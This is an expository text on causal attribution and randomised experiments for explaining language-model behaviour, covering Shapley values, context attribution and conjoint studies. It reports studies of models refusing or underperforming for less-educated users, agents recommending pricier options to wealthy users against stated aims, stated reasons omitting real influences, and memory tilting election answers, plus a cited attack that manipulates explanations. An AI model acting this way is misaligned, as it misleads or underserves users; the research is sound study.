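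Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the popular SHAP software in 2017, defined its values conditionally but used the interventional calculation as an approximation because it was easier. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional calculation was the right one to use and that the conditional definition was wrong. They wanted to stop other researchers from replacing the interventional calculation with more accurate estimates of the conditional values.

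The main objection to the interventional version is that it may use inputs that never occur. If an analyst shuffles users' ages and jobs independently, some prompts will be assigned to a ten-year-old anaesthetist. Records of real use contain no such prompts, which violates positivity. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the analyst treats pixels as "absent" by blacking them out, the explanation for a real photograph of a dog will partly reflect this tendency. The paper also cites work by Slack and colleagues, who manipulated a model's explanations by changing its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) concludes from such problems that analysts should use only realistic inputs,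 and offers two ways to estimate the conditional version.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In one test, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced them one at a time with the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out.

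The gene example is a good reason to use the conditional version when the model is only a tool for studying something else, but a weaker one when the model itself is the subject. Chen and colleagues also found that a different training penalty made the model spread its weight over correlated genes, which spread the interventional values over those genes too.

The interventional version better suits the question of what makes an assistant refuse, and limiting which inputs count can address the objection about unrealistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes this compromise. Two of them, together with Janzing, had argued for the interventional version. They now accept that it can depend on irrelevant behaviour, but they still reject the conditional version as too dependent on the distribution of the data.

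Correlation also affects the variance shares. Among these users, the profession's share is 17.5% when the analyst enters it first, and the risk's share is 92.2% when it comes first, so the two add up to about 110%. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that first-order Sobol indices can add up to more than the total variance when inputs are dependent. Shapley effects, which Owen proposed in 2014, restore a sum of 100% by applying the Shapley value to the variance. Averaging the profession's 17.5% with the 7.8% it adds after the risk (counting the interaction) gives it a Shapley effect of 12.6%, and the risk gets the other 87.4%. However, the calculation uses conditional averages, so the profession's 12.6% still includes variation that the risk produces.

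### What the impossibility theorems show

An analyst might hope to use attributions to predict the result of an edit: if the profession has a negative value, removing it should increase refusals. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing, for a large class of methods. Their result covers any method with two properties. A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

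$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the model's output along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, and bases the answer only on the attribution. The *sensitivity* of this test is the chance that it detects a falling output when the output does fall, and its *specificity* is the chance that it does not report a fall when the output rises. Both refer to the worst case over all the models under consideration. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

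$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip does as well as this.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose an assistant's refusal rate depends only on the dose mentioned in a question. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the refusal rate at that dose minus the average over all doses. If the rate is 20% and the average is 30%, the attribution is −10 points. But the refusal rate near that dose could be rising, falling or flat, because the attribution also depends on refusal rates at doses far away. The proof extends this to many features by constructing, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, a model that has both.

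The theorem applies only to model classes flexible enough to include those constructions, such as neural networks. It also assumes that the feature is continuous, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. The stated profession has only two values, so the theorem does not apply to it, but a similar problem remains. Suppose a second assistant refuses low-risk questions 25% of the time without a profession and 5% with one, and refuses high-risk questions 40% of the time either way. With a low-risk question and no profession as the baseline, the profession is assigned −10 points for a high-risk question that states one, the same as for the original assistant. Yet deleting the profession from that question would raise refusals by 20 points in the original assistant and would not change them in the second.

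Users can still learn about a model in several ways despite the theorems. Attributions do reveal the behaviour of a linear model, and the slope of the output correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change in a feature. The user can also always try the change and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether ten features affect the output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This number grows exponentially with the number of features. A developer who has one particular edit in mind needs only two prompts, each sent enough times to average out random variation.

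Because the theorem is about the worst case, real models could still have enough structure to make attributions useful. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They asked whether attributions could identify the direction in which to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. None of these networks was a language model, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about prompts, but they give reason to require evidence before reading an attribution as the effect of an edit.

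*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, for simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also reports that attributions to whole groups of features can represent functions that attributions to single features cannot. This is one reason to work with larger pieces of a prompt.

### Removing parts of a prompt

*Context attribution* uses pieces of the prompt's text as the features, which is convenient when a prompt contains long documents or earlier messages. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) divides the text into sentences. Single tokens would create far too many combinations to test, and paragraphs could hide which part mattered.

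One of the best-known methods is ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024. It removes various sets of segments and measures, each time, how probable the model's original response still is. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

$$g(m) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i m_i$$

Here m_i is 1 if segment *i* stays in the prompt and 0 if it is removed, g is a score based on the probability of the original response, and the weight w_i is the segment's attribution. The fitting procedure favours formulas with most weights at zero.

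*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite with three other recent methods. AttriBoT approximates *leave-one-out* scores, which measure the change from removing one segment at a time. TracLLM combines such scores with a search procedure to handle long prompts. TokenShapley estimates Shapley-style values for individual tokens.

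Leave-one-out scores can miss the effect of repeated information. Suppose a user mentions her profession twice in a high-risk prompt, and the invented assistant responds to two mentions the same way as to one. Deleting either mention leaves the refusal rate at 40%, so each scores zero, even though deleting both would raise the rate to 60%. The Shapley value gives each mention −10 points.

The same thing can happen when the model learned the information in training, and in that case the analyst cannot delete the second copy. To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from texts left out of the training. After training, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to give lower scores. The ranking of the passages also changed a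 lot. For all four methods tested, its agreement with the ranking before training was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. When the scores were used to tell which passages the model had seen in training, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure of the methods, because a passage that supports the answer may look irrelevant. The criticism is fair if the scores are meant to show readers which documents to check. But a low score can be correct as a measure of causal effect. If the model would give the same answer without the passage, the passage has little effect, however well it supports the answer.

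The choice of test also affects which method looks best. On Llama 3 8B and one set of questions, ContextCite reached 0.97 and TracLLM 0.64 on a correlation-like measure of how well their scores matched the actual changes in the response's probability. But ContextCite fits its weights to predict those changes. When Trinh and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked passages were sufficient and necessary for a *correct* answer, TracLLM came first in seven of nine comparisons. A developer who cares about refusals should also generate new answers with and without a segment, since removing it may make the original wording less likely without changing whether the assistant refuses.

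Reasoning models add another difficulty because they write intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps can be *mediators*, meaning variables that the treatment changes and that in turn affect the outcome. A stated profession might lead the assistant to write that the user is probably a clinician, and that sentence might then lead it to answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that many methods add up only the direct influence of the prompt on each new token, so they miss influence that passes through text the model has already written. The paper's method, CAGE, builds a graph of the influences between tokens and adds them up along every path from the prompt to the answer. Deleting the profession and regenerating the whole response would also capture the indirect influence, but would not separate it from the direct influence.

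### Regression on measured features

Researchers can't delete a sentence's length or grammar the way they can delete the sentence itself, so they measure these properties in many prompts and fit a regression that uses them to predict the model's behaviour. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) did this for a software engineering task in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*. The models had to classify requirements as functional (what the software should do) or non-functional (how well it should do it, such as how fast or how securely).

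The researchers started with 100 pairs of definitions of these two classes. They chose 30 linguistic properties, such as sentence length and the depth of the grammatical structure, and asked Qwen3 32B to rewrite each pair three times for each property, once to lower it, once to keep it the same and once to raise it. This produced 9,000 prompts. Five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2, Falcon3, Granite 3.2, Ministral and Llama 3) then classified 625 requirements with every prompt. The researchers used software to measure 124 features of the definitions and used these features to predict the models' performance.

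Their best regression method, a random forest, explained 38 to 42% of the variance in performance between prompts, depending on the performance measure. To rank the features, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The most important feature was the proportion of noun compounds, such as "performance efficiency". Average word length came second, followed by measures of how often words like "and" joined items. High values of these features went with worse performance. Variety of vocabulary was among the least important features.

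The ranking was similar across the five models, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. One exception was the number of tokens, which ranked first for Llama 3 but between 12th and 51st for the others.

Motger and colleagues use these results to give practical advice, such as writing "requirements about system quality" in place of "system quality requirements". But a feature can predict performance without affecting it. They found that the definitions with many compounds and long words contained technical terms from a software quality standard, sometimes in lists of up to 23 items. The models may have done worse because of these definitions' content, length or grammar. Splitting up the compounds would change only the grammar, and we cannot tell from the regression whether that would help.

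The study's own results include a clear example of this. The four simplest features, which include text length and word length, had the highest average importance of any group, but on their own they explained only 0.3% of the variance in one of the main performance measures. Motger and colleagues interpret length as a proxy for other features of the text, and advise against shortening prompts for its own sake. The same caution should apply to compounds. Motger and colleagues also acknowledge that importance scores can divide credit arbitrarily between correlated features.

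Some of the random forest's predictive power may come from recognising the original definitions. Each of the 100 pairs had 90 rewrites, and the researchers balanced the training and test data by the property and target of the rewrite, so rewrites of the same pair could appear in both. If some original definitions worked better than others, the random forest could have learned to identify them from their grammar without learning anything about the effect of grammar.

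The rewriting was also only partly successful. Only 31% of the properties moved in the intended direction both when the rewrites tried to lower them and when they tried to raise them. Some properties could not be lowered, such as the number of sentences in a one-sentence definition. Much of the variation in the regression was therefore an unintended effect of the rewriting.

The same 9,000 prompts could support a more direct test, because every original pair has one version written to lower each property and another written to raise it. The average difference in performance between these versions would estimate the effect of the rewriting instruction. If a researcher instead randomised the features themselves, the average effect of switching one feature would be its *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), a standard estimand in randomised experiments on prompts.

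## What do experiments that randomise features of the prompt find?

A researcher can randomise the features of a prompt by building it from parts chosen at random. For the invented assistant, one coin flip could decide whether the question is high-risk and another whether the user states a profession. A *factorial* experiment varies several features and covers their combinations. In a *conjoint* experiment, the respondent sees profiles, such as job applicants with randomly chosen schooling and experience, and rates them or picks one. Market researchers and political scientists use conjoint experiments to study people's preferences, but the respondent can also be a language model.

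Deciding by coin flip whether a prompt states a profession satisfies two of the four assumptions behind a causal comparison. Nothing influences both the coin flip and the refusal, so there is no unmeasured confounding. Every question could have come with or without a profession, so positivity holds. Among users who mostly state a profession when they ask something risky, stating one appeared to raise refusals by 17 points. With the coin flip, prompts with and without a profession contain the same mix of questions, and stating one lowers refusals by 10 points.

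These guarantees apply to the whole assigned sentence, including its wording and whatever the model infers from it. To separate the effect of the profession from the effect of the wording, the researcher also needs to test rewordings that keep the same meaning.

### The average marginal component effect

Most conjoint experiments estimate the AMCE, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it in terms of potential outcomes. For a feature *j* with two values,

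$$\mathrm{AMCE}_j = E_{A_{-j}\sim\pi}\left[\bar{Y}(1, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(0, A_{-j})\right]$$

Here A₋ⱼ stands for all the other features, π for their distribution, and Ȳ for the average potential outcome at the given values. The AMCE is the change in the average outcome when feature *j* switches from 0 to 1 and the other features stay fixed, averaged over every combination of those other features, with each combination weighted by its probability under π.

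If the researcher randomises each feature independently, the other features have the same distribution whether feature *j* is 0 or 1. The AMCE is then just the difference between two averages, and a linear regression with an indicator for each feature estimates it. For the invented assistant, with R = 1 for a high-risk question, the regression is

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_A A + \beta_R R + \varepsilon$$

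With the four kinds of prompt equally common, α is 10%, β_A is −10 points and β_R is +45 points. These coefficients give predicted refusal rates of 10%, 0%, 55% and 45%. Each is 5 points off the true rate because the regression leaves out the interaction between risk and profession. But β_A still equals the AMCE exactly. The regression does not have to describe the assistant's behaviour correctly for this to hold, because randomisation has already balanced the groups.

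Factorial designs also need fewer prompts, because the same answers can be used to estimate the effects of several features. If the researcher sends 1,000 prompts once each, comparing the averages gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the effect of the profession. The same answers give the effect of risk with a standard error of 2.4 points, and could give the effects of several more features. Interactions need more answers to estimate with the same precision. The effect of the profession among high-risk questions uses only half of the answers, and its standard error is 4.4 points.

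Drawing finished texts at random does not randomise their features independently, so estimates of those features' effects can still be biased. *MoCa* (2023), an early study to estimate AMCEs for language models, used stories that other researchers had written for experiments on causal and moral judgement. It presented them in random order, but their features remained in the combinations the original writers had chosen, and the paper acknowledges that the selection of stories may have biased its estimates.

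### Averaged over which prompts?

Because the AMCE averages over the other features, it changes when their distribution changes. In the invented table, a stated profession matters only for high-risk questions, so its AMCE is −20 points times their share:

| Share of high-risk questions | AMCE of stating a profession |
|---|---|
| 20% | −4 points |
| 50% | −10 points |
| 80% | −16 points |

Three research teams could test the same assistant without error and publish these three figures. Researchers usually make all values of a feature equally likely. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint studies they reviewed in political science journals used this uniform distribution, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice.

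De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed a survey experiment by Ono and Burden in which American respondents chose between invented candidates with 13 randomised attributes. In the original analysis, being a woman made almost no difference to candidates for Congress (−0.09 points). When De la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, separately for each party, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats. The original null result came from averaging over many unrealistic candidates, such as politicians with a mix of positions that neither party would nominate.

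A developer who wants to know how a sentence affects refusals in practice should therefore match the frequencies of the other features to those in real traffic, or at least report the effect separately for each kind of question. This matters most when the AMCE is near zero, because that result shows only that the average effect is weak, as *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out.

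### Which hotel does the assistant recommend?

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, ran a conjoint experiment with 12 language models as respondents. Each prompt described a traveller, listed five invented hotels and asked the model to recommend one. All the hotels had four stars and a central location. Seven attributes varied independently: guest rating, number of reviews, age of the latest review, whether the management replies to reviews, chain or independent ownership, price, and an environmental certificate called Green Key. The order of the hotels was also random.

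The traveller was a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who care about sustainability. Combining these three with nine wordings of the request, and using 112 choice sets for each combination, gave 3,024 choice sets per model. Baig and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. They estimated AMCEs with the regression described above, pooling the models:

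| Attribute | Comparison | Change in chance of recommendation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 |
| | 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 |
| Price per night | $189 instead of $129 | −21.4 |
| | $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 |
| Green Key certificate | present instead of absent | +11.6 |
| Number of reviews | 420 instead of 45 | +2.3 |
| | 2,100 instead of 45 | +8.3 |
| Latest review | 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 |
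| Management replies | present instead of absent | +0.1 |
| Ownership | chain instead of independent | −1.8 |
| Place in the list | second instead of first | −2.1 |
| | third instead of first | −2.4 |
| | fourth instead of first | −3.6 |
| | fifth instead of first | −3.7 |

The model picks one of five hotels, so the average hotel has a 20% chance of being picked. The table implies that the model picked hotels rated 3.9 about 6% of the time and hotels rated 4.7 about 38% of the time.

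Only one hotel can be chosen, so a better rating for one lowers the chances of the other four. The AMCE handles this interference between hotels by averaging over the other hotels' attributes too, so these figures are specific to lists where those attributes are random. A 4.7 rating would presumably help less if every other hotel also had 4.7. Conjoint studies usually also assume that the order of the profiles does not matter. It did matter here, but the order was random, so it did not favour any attribute.

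The pooled figures average over large differences between models. The effect of the Green Key certificate ranged from +0.2 points in one model to +29.9 in another. List order had almost no effect in most models, but in Gemini 2.0 Flash the first place brought an advantage of about 26 points. The pooled effects therefore also depend on the mix of models, in this case 12, including four from Anthropic, three from Google and one from OpenAI. Adding or dropping a single model could noticeably change the pooled effect of list order.

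The effects also depended on the traveller. Baig and colleagues converted the AMCEs into money to compare them. A $120 price increase had an effect of minus 30 points, or a quarter of a point per dollar, so the certificate's 11.6 points were worth about $46 a night. The certificate was worth $65 to the couple who care about sustainability and $37 to the family. Belonging to a chain had the same effect as a $16.50 price increase for the couple and made no detectable difference for the business traveller.

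By the same conversion, coming first in the list was worth about $12 a night. This figure is rough because the effect of price is far from linear. The first $60 of the increase produced a drop of 21 points, and the next $60 a drop of only 9. First place was worth about $8 at the rate for cheap hotels and about $20 at the rate for expensive ones.

Baig and colleagues predicted that belonging to a chain would help a hotel, but it hurt slightly. They mistakenly count this hypothesis among the ten of 12 that the data supported, and state that no result had the opposite sign to its prediction. They tested only whether the effect differed from zero, not whether it had the predicted sign.

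#### Stated reasons

Baig and colleagues also required each model to give a reason for its choice, so they could compare the attributes it mentioned with those that affected its choices. They measured an attribute's importance by the size of its largest AMCE as a share of the total, which was 36% for rating and 34% for price. For each model, they then ranked the attributes by importance and by how often its reasons mentioned them. The rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.85, so the reasons were informative but incomplete.

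The number of reviews accounted for 9% of the importance, yet the models rarely mentioned it. Chain ownership accounted for 2%, but one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons. The mismatch for chain ownership is weak evidence that the reasons were false, because a reason concerns one choice and the AMCE is an average. If belonging to a chain counted for a hotel in some choices and against it in others, a model could mention it often and truthfully while the AMCE for chain ownership stayed near zero. List order provides clearer evidence, because it appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons even though the randomisation shows that it changed some of the choices. A developer who relied on Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations would have missed list order, one of the largest influences on its recommendations.

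#### How far the results carry

The AMCEs were stable when the researchers changed how they posed the question. Presenting the hotels as web search results changed no AMCE by more than 1.3 points, and asking for the reason before the choice changed none by more than 0.8. A test across all 40 invented hotel names found an effect, although the names were supposed to have none. The researchers assigned the names at random, so this effect could not bias the other estimates.

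Eight of the 11 models tested for consistency picked the same hotel in all five repeats of each of 108 choice sets, which is surprisingly consistent for a temperature of 0.7. The choices may have been easy, but the service may also have been returning stored answers, which is worth checking.

The uniform distribution is the main obstacle to applying the results. Real hotels with high ratings tend to charge more, but in the experiment a 4.7 rating was as likely at $129 as at $249. The experiment also started with a list of five hotels, so it did not test how an assistant finds hotels to consider. Two of the three researchers work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also supplied the computing resources.

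### Invented users

The same method can vary the description of the user instead of the options. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara did an early version of this at MIT in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the results show how models behaved in 2024.

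On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Only Claude 3 Opus refused more often, declining almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers and 3.6% with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused slightly less often than they did without one. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* gives an example in which Claude declined a question about nuclear bombs from a less educated Russian user but answered it correctly for a highly educated one. Country mattered less on its own. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for those from Iran, while the other two models showed essentially no difference.

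The experiment measures the effects of whole biographies, because their features were not randomised independently. In one refusal, Claude mentioned the user's "small village", so at least one biography combined low education with rural life. A language model had written most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such texts tend towards caricature, which may have exaggerated the results. A plain statement that the user left school at 16 might have had a much smaller effect.

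In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University (2026) tested whether an AI agent recommends more expensive options to wealthier people. An agent is a model that can use software tools, here to search a catalogue and look up its user. The invented users, all called Alex, differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The full factorial design included every combination of two values for each feature, giving 2⁵ = 32 users. Every wealthy Alex had a poor counterpart who was the same in the other four respects.

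Each Alex asked for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. The agent searched 200 options and recommended five, and the outcome measured was the average price of those five. Each request used one of five opening sentences and one of four aims: no stated preference, the cheapest option, the best quality, or a strict limit such as a maximum price. Across all the Alexes, this gave 640 requests per model in each domain, each repeated under 13 conditions that varied what the agent could find out about Alex. With 13 models and three domains, the total was about 325,000 runs.

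When the agents could look up a user's full profile, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain with usable data. For flights, the gap was $198 for Claude Opus 4.8, $177 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $92 for GPT-5.5 and $13 for GPT-5-nano. For insurance, it reached $284 a month with Opus 4.8. Compared with runs in which the agent knew nothing about the user, the profiles raised the average recommended fare by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones.

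Wealthier users may well prefer a better seat, so a price gap does not necessarily mean they were served worse. The gap is harder to defend when users asked for the cheapest flight. On those requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, a gap of $208. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20. The $208 is a difference between two averages of five flights, so the cheapest flight could still have been among the five recommended to a wealthy user. Priyanshu and colleagues instead describe it as how much more a user's flight cost than the cheapest one.

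The researchers also blocked parts of the profile. Without the financial part, the gap for flights fell to between −$11 and +$17, which they take as evidence that financial information causes the gap. The conclusion is right, but the design made this result almost inevitable. When the agent cannot see Alex's finances, each wealthy Alex looks exactly like the matching poor one, so any remaining gap is due to chance. Among real people, job and neighbourhood indicate wealth, so hiding their finances could leave much of the gap in place. An experiment with balanced attributes cannot estimate how much.

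Blocking employment instead widened the gap for flights in 12 of the 13 models. For insurance, GPT-5.5's gap rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. This is plausibly because the agent gives each remaining piece of information more weight when it has less to read. In another part of the study, the agent had to learn about Alex from an inbox of ten emails, only two of them about money. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap for flights was $91 when it could open all ten emails and $175 when it could open two. In the second case, it read both financial emails first in 97% of runs. The effect of wealth thus depends on how much else the agent knows about the user, just as any AMCE depends on other features.

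The contrast between rich and poor was also extreme. One email to the wealthy Alex mentions capital gains of $847,000, while its counterpart mentions wages of $31,400. Each of the 32 users appears equally often, so executives who live paycheck to paycheck count as much as wealthy ones. The models also ran without the instructions and tools of a commercial product. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026), OpenAI responded that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

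### Real users with memory on and off

An invented profile states a few facts clearly, whereas the history of a real account may contain hundreds of conversations, most of them irrelevant to the question. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied the effect of such histories just before the American midterm elections of November 2026 and reported preliminary results in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026).

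The study recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent each political question four times through each participant's account, twice with memory on, so that ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations, and twice with memory off. Two models from different companies rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told whether memory had been on.

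The repeats show how much the answers vary by chance. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) larger than the difference between two answers without memory. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which suggests that it did not only make them more erratic. The shift was subtle, and ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

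The researchers repeated the study with 167 users about a week after the election (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for*, 2026). The extra difference due to memory was 0.16 standard deviations. The shift towards the user's party was 0.08 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). Together, the two rounds are good evidence that memory changes the answers and weaker evidence that it shifts them towards the user's party.

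Open recommendations rose to 34 of 616. Personalisation cannot explain the increase, since 17 came with memory on and 17 with it off. The rate could have risen because the election was over, or because the questions were now about whom the user *should have* voted for. The timing and the wording changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Switching memory on and off identifies the effect of ChatGPT's access to a person's stored history, averaged over these users and questions. The experiment compares each person only with themselves, so age, income, party and everything else about them stays fixed. Any constant bias in the two judges also cancels out. The main threat is interference, since a later answer with memory on could draw on an earlier test question if ChatGPT had stored it.

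The memory setting applies to the whole history at once, so switching it off cannot isolate which part mattered. Switching it off also doesn't make the user anonymous, because ChatGPT often still has access to the account holder's name, approximate location and usage data. The measured effect may therefore understate how much answers depend on who is asking.

Differences *between* users are harder to attribute because party was not randomly assigned. If Democrats and Republicans receive different answers, the reason could be their politics, but it could also be their age, their job, where they live or the subjects they usually discuss. Memory causes the two groups to move in opposite directions, but ChatGPT may be responding to something correlated with party, such as an interest in farming or climate policy. To test this, researchers would have to randomise the history, for example by adding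 a conversation about one of these subjects to half of the accounts before asking the questions.

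## Does editing a prompt change only the feature it was meant to change?

Adding a sentence to a prompt at random shows the effect of that sentence, but researchers usually want to know the effect of the fact it states. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a patient's gender affects a model's diagnosis. The model receives gender only as words, such as "he", "Mr" or "28F", so the researcher has to replace those words in the patient's description. The new text may also differ in length and rhythm, split into different tokens, or contain combinations of words that are rarer in the training data. The edit is therefore a *compound treatment*, meaning that it changes both the feature and the words that express it.

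*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much unintended changes to a prompt could matter. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 vignettes changed a model's answer to 14.9% of them, while rewording one sentence without changing the gender changed its answer to 14.1%.

### Versions of a treatment

Compound treatments can violate the consistency assumption. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome under treatment *a* in version *k*, which here means the surgeon. The versions can be ignored if

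$$Y(a,k) = Y(a,k')$$

for every patient and every pair of versions. This condition is known as *treatment variation irrelevance*.

The invented assistant refuses 40% of high-risk questions from users who state a profession and 60% from users who state no profession. Suppose half of the users who state one write "I'm a nurse" and the assistant refuses them 45% of the time, while the other half write "As a registered nurse, I need to know" and it refuses them 35% of the time. The shorter wording then lowers refusals by 15 points and the longer one by 25. The average effect of "stating a profession" is −20 points because the two wordings are equally common. If nine in ten of these users chose the shorter one, it would be −16 points.

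Yang and colleagues take three remedies from this literature. One is to define the treatment so precisely that any remaining differences between versions don't matter. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, argues for such precision, and Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, applies it to the London cholera epidemic of 1854. "Does drinking water kill?" becomes a question about drinking from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September, compared with drinking only from other pumps. For a prompt, the equivalent is the effect of replacing "28F" with "28M" in a given set of vignettes. This effect is well defined, and a researcher can measure it by sending both versions. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) similarly treats the whole text as the treatment. However, a result this specific may not apply to a patient who writes "I'm a woman".

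Another remedy is to express the feature in several ways, such as with pronouns, abbreviations and first names, and check whether the effect is about the same each time. If it isn't, a researcher can estimate an average over the versions. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that when the treatment is randomised, the difference between the two groups' averages equals the average effect across versions, weighted by how common each version was in the study. This holds even if nobody recorded who got which version.

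Without randomisation, the analyst also has to adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and the version. In VanderWeele and Hernán's numerical example, a patient's health plan affects both the chance of surgery and the choice of surgeon. The true effect of surgery is 28.6 points, but an analysis that ignores the health plan gives 27.1. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) points out that even a correct average applies only where the mix of versions is the same.

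Some researchers think hidden versions are an unnecessary idea. Lundberg presents Judea Pearl's view that consistency is a theorem that follows from a correct causal diagram, so whatever distinguishes the versions should appear in the diagram as its own variable. This disagreement makes little practical difference for prompts, since either way someone has to work out what else the edit changed. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) try to do this statistically in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They show that simple estimates are biased because the same text contains both the treatment and the other features, and propose a correction that separates the two before estimating the effect.

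### A matched paraphrase

Yang and colleagues ask whether editing a feature changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size does. They describe their method as a form of averaging over versions, but it is mainly this comparison.

Larger paraphrases change more answers. On one medical question, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%. The researchers therefore match each paraphrase to the gender swap in size. They count the tokens that the swap inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the length of the original. They ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same fraction, to within half a percentage point, and give it up to 50 attempts. If none comes close enough, they generally use the closest one that does not exceed the target. In one 58-token vignette, swapping the gender changed one token ("28F"),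 and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" pain to "fairly intense".

They also use a simpler baseline that adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

The simplest way to measure a change in output is the *flip rate*, the share of cases where the answer differs. It misses changes in probability that leave the most likely answer the same. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the probabilities directly. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for each answer before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

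$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The JSD is 0 when the two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If an edit lowers the chance of a refusal from 60% to 40%, the most likely response changes and the JSD is 0.029. If it lowers the chance from 95% to 75%, refusal is still the most likely response, but the JSD is higher, at 0.061.

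*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) found this difference in real models when it tested how they choose between two people, A and B, in medical allocation decisions. Information about caregiving shifted DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities towards Person B more than any other combination of model and attribute did, yet it flipped only 19% of the decisions. In some conditions, Person B's probability started too far below 50% for even a large shift to change the choice. However, JSD requires the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models such as Claude do not provide.

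For each vignette *i*, Yang and colleagues subtract the divergence that the paraphrase causes from the divergence that the gender swap causes:

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

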